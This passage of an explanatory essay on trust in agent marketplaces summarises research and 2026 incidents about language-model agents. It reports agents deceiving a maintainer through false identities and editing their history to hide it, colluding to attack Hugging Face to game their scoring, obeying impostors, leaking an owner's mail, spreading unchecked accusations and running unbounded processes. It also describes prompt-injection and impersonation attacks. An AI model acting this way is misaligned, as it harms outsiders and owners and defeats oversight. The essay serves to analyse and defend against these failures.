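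An entry fee works without anyone judging disputes, but it is hard to set. A fraudster who sells only useless parts makes 300 euros from each new name, so the fee would have to be at least that high. An honest seller earning 100 euros per part would need three sales to earn it back.

Friedman and Resnick show that differences in wealth make this worse. Suppose rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A fee that deters the rich from cheating for 1 extra point must cost the poor more than 100 points, but the poor can expect to gain only 10 from taking part.

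A system can verify people's identities without revealing them to everyone else. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary give each person only one identifier per market, using a technique called blind signatures. The technique works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant puts a new name inside, seals the envelope and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the signature goes through to the paper inside. The applicant can now prove that the new name is genuine, but the intermediary does not know what it is. The intermediary might still guess whose name it is if it appears in the market shortly afterwards, so applicants should wait before using it.

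This does not work as well for firms, because one person can often register several companies. It also prevents an honest seller with an unfairly bad record from starting again.

Tying reports to payments makes fake reports more expensive, as long as the marketplace checks the payments. A seller could still buy its own parts through fake customers and lose only the marketplace's commission. At a commission of 5%, a fake sale of a 300-euro part costs 15 euros, so eleven cost 165 euros. The seller would more than recover this by selling one useless part to a clinic. A payment also doesn't show that a report is true, because a competitor could buy a cheap cable just to complain about it.

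A deposit is the only defence in the table that protects the clinic if the seller's whole record is fake. With a full deposit of 300 euros, the clinic does not need to read the reports, as long as the marketplace judges the part correctly.

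## How language-model agents treat strangers

A deposit protects the clinic only if its agent asks for one, and a seller's record helps only if the agent checks it before paying. These protections therefore depend on how language-model agents behave towards people and programs they don't know. The evidence comes from experiments and from two incidents in July 2026, when agents under test acted against outsiders in ways that nobody had planned. The incidents show that such conduct is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

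### Choosing a seller in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which language-model agents both bought and sold. Each buyer agent acted for a customer who wanted, for example, a certain dish from a restaurant with live music. It could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. The seller agents knew their own menus and prices but not the customers' budgets. All the customers and businesses were fictional, and the businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and a few smaller open models.

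They scored each purchase by what the customer gained from it:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The same formula covers the clinic, which gains 200 euros from a sound part and loses 300 from a useless one.

Buyer agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. That rule ignores features such as live music, which the agents could ask about.

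In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not generally do better.

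Part of the explanation may be that the agents tended to take the first offer they received. When offers arrived one after another, every model accepted the first between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. This tendency was weakest when GPT-4.1 agents hired contractors, but they still accepted 60% of first offers and only 13.3% of third ones. Bansal and colleagues warn that sellers in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

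A buyer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, but a dishonest seller may well answer first, because it doesn't need to check whether it has the part. Suppose one of the clinic's three sellers is a cheat. If the agent chose at random, the clinic would gain 33 euros on average. If the cheat answers first and the agent takes the first offer 60% of the time, the clinic loses 100 euros on average. If the agent always takes the first offer, the clinic loses the full 300 euros.

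The clinic could have an ordinary program collect the offers until a deadline and show them to the agent together. This might work with the better models. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in one set of search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, would still be a poor buyer, since it picked the third restaurant listed 57.1% of the time.

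### Invented awards and warnings about rivals

The researchers also let some sellers use their descriptions to claim awards they had not won, make up reviews, falsely warn of food poisoning at other restaurants, or attempt prompt injection. Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the stronger form of prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest seller, and ordinary sales tricks also increased what they paid it.

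A model that resists deception can still be careless in other ways. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every lie but was among the worst at waiting for a second offer. A clinic that tested its agent only with false advertising would miss its tendency to accept offers too soon.

Claims of official authority have also worked on a later model. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacking agent learned without human guidance to imitate institutional sources to mislead agents running on GPT-5.1. False compliance requirements accounted for 54% of its direct successes.

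The simulated market had no reviews, refunds or repeat customers, and neither side learned from earlier sales. The results therefore apply best to a first purchase from a stranger when there is no reputation system to consult. Real sellers would probably adapt by answering faster, and real buyers might complain and switch to a better agent. AI companies have released several generations of models since the experiment.

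### Whom deployed agents obeyed

The buyer agents in that market had a clear task and one customer each. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in a messier situation. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, files and its own computer, where it could run commands. The agents also shared a chat server with each other and with people. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

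The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and got an agent to send him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for more, it sent him the full text of nine emails unrelated to him.

Another agent refused to give a researcher the social security number that appeared in one of its owner's emails. But when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number and the owner's bank details. It reacted to the wording of the request without considering what its answer would reveal. It also never established whether the researcher had any right to read the owner's mail.

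A researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account was the same as before and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name as proof of identity, followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, and let the impostor reassign control over it. Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one of them found this weakness.

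An agent can also come under a stranger's control gradually. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful ones. The agent then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also passed the rules on to another agent without being told to.

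### Agents as unreliable witnesses

A reputation system needs accurate reports, and some of these agents would have been poor sources. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as an agent's owner accused a named person of threatening violence and told the agent to warn as many others as possible. The agent emailed its contacts without checking the accusation. It also tried to publish the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented it.

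The same agent was itself the subject of a misleading report. A researcher had given it a made-up password and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program, but its owner then found the message still in the online mailbox. When the agent wrote about this on Moltbook, an agent from outside the laboratory put it on an "arrests" list for stealing the password. A buyer who relied on that list would have wrongly believed the agent was a thief, although nobody had set out to damage its reputation. Signed reports would have shown who made the accusation but not that it was false.

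The agents were also careless with computing resources. A researcher asked two of them to keep responding to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Another request, to watch a file for changes, left two programs running with no instruction to stop. If agents from different companies kept exchanging messages this way, both companies could run up costs before a person noticed.

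The agents did resist some attacks. One refused to pass a disguised malicious message to other agents and rejected more than 14 attempts to gain special privileges with fake labels of authority. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. So talking to other agents can make an agent either more or less careful.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that these failures were possible and did not estimate how common they are. The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attack, the software was at an early stage, and the agents had unusually broad permissions. Most of the worst cases involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, but the study did not put both models through the same tests, so it is not a fair comparison.

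### False identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, described the first of the two incidents covered here in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. The agents had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and nobody asked them to deceive anyone. Investigators found that in 10 of 122 runs, the agents also took action against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in total.

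| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

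This resembles a Sybil attack on one person's judgement. It failed because the maintainer judged the code, not the number of people who seemed to support it.

The test conditions probably made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking activity. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

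AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but thought that several attempts had come close to succeeding. It could not tell when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. This matters for understanding the agent's conduct, but the maintainer had to deal with the deception either way.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs, but this is not a reliable estimate of its usual behaviour, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent and the runs influenced one another. That agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

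### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents cooperated much more in OpenAI's test earlier that month. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

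Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers switched off. Many had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way. The task set's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have this flaw. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and tried to learn from Hugging Face's systems how OpenAI scored their answers.

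The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that OpenAI would check how they had obtained them. METR understands that no such check existed, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

Agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressured them to volunteer.

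In dealing with one another, the agents followed many of the norms one would want between strangers, but they did not show Hugging Face the same consideration. Within the group, they shared notes, answered questions and warned newcomers about information that might spoil their chances. They also developed signals for claiming a piece of work or asking others to stop, much as groups of agents in other experiments settled on conventions nobody had given them.

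The group also had leaders nobody had appointed. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, though OpenAI had given it no authority over other agents. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work from it, directly or through others.

It is unclear how much the agents acted from loyalty and how much from obedience. They may have treated other agents' requests as instructions, and one researcher noted that their training had included some cooperation with other agents. METR did not investigate this explanation. If the cause was obedience, developers could teach agents to check who is entitled to give them orders. An agent inclined to help its peers would also need a reason to consider people outside the group.

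METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but could not rule it out.

### What better credentials would have prevented

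The failures fall into five groups, although some events belong to more than one.

| Failure | Example | Would better credentials have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discourtesy | Two agents exchange messages for nine days | No |
| Misplaced trust | A buyer believes in an invented award | Yes, if the buyer checks the award |
| Misplaced trust | A buyer accepts the first offer without comparing | No |
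| Obedience to someone without authority | An agent accepts an impostor as its owner | Yes |
| Obedience to someone without authority | An agent gives a stranger its owner's emails | Not on their own |
| Deception | An agent poses as several people to a maintainer | Partly |
| Loyalty within a group against outsiders | Agents help one another attack Hugging Face | No |

The impostor incident is the clearest argument for requiring credentials. If the agent had accepted control instructions only with the owner's digital signature, copying the owner's display name would not have worked. An ordinary program, not the language model, should check the signature, as with the clinic's spending limit.

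The stranger who obtained the emails did not pose as the owner. Even if the agent had verified his identity, it could still have sent them, because it had no firm rule about what he was allowed to see. Credentials would have helped only alongside access control, such as a program that released private mail only on the owner's signed request.

Invented awards are easy to expose if the organisation that gives an award signs a certificate for it. Hurried buying needs a different remedy, such as a waiting period. Limits on time and spending would have ended the nine-day conversation, whoever the two agents were.

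Limiting each person to one verified account would have made it harder for the agent in the British test to pose as several people. It would also have prevented anonymous contributions to public software, which some honest programmers would regret. An agent with a single verified account could still have submitted harmful code under an innocent description.

Credentials did little to protect Hugging Face, partly because the agents found working ones left exposed on the internet. Tying credentials to a private key would have prevented this, but the agents also exploited flaws in the company's software. OpenAI could have prevented much of the cooperation among its agents by separating them properly, and might have noticed it sooner by monitoring them as a group.

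Some events involved two failures. Requiring proof of the owner's identity would have stopped the researcher who ordered the false warning about violence. But the agent might have spread the same accusation if its real owner had believed it, so it also needed to check serious claims before repeating them.

### How far the results apply to ordinary use

Most of the agents did not do this. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, and only a small share of OpenAI's agents joined the message board. Even if OpenAI had started only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have been 6% of them.

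These figures are less reassuring than they look. Many of OpenAI's other agents may never have found the board, so their absence from the attack does not show that they would have refused to join. Taking part was normal among the agents already on the board. The five models that did not misbehave in the British test averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would have about an 8% chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

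A stronger reason for caution is that the tests differed greatly from ordinary use. Both incidents involved models working without their usual filters on hacking tasks, some of them impossible. METR thinks cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the Hugging Face attack. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. A purchasing agent with a solvable task and a 400-euro limit has much less reason and opportunity to attack anyone.

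Filters against hacking would not stop the everyday failures, however, because accepting the first offer or forwarding an email does not look dangerous. Those failures occurred during ordinary tasks, although in the study of deployed agents people were deliberately looking for weaknesses. For the clinic, a careless purchase or a leaked patient record is a more likely problem than an agent that creates false identities.

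The rates in these studies may be out of date for the agents people use now, because models and oversight change quickly. GPT-4.1 resisted tricks that worked on GPT-4o. Since the incidents, OpenAI has deactivated the research model, and AISI has begun to tighten internet access and add monitoring that can block actions during a test. Newer models can also be worse in some ways, since a more capable agent can keep up a deception for longer, as the British test showed.

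The clinic would learn more by testing the agent it plans to use, with invented sellers, impostors and requests for private information. It would need about 300 trial purchases to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of purchases, and it would have to repeat them whenever the agent's maker replaced the model.
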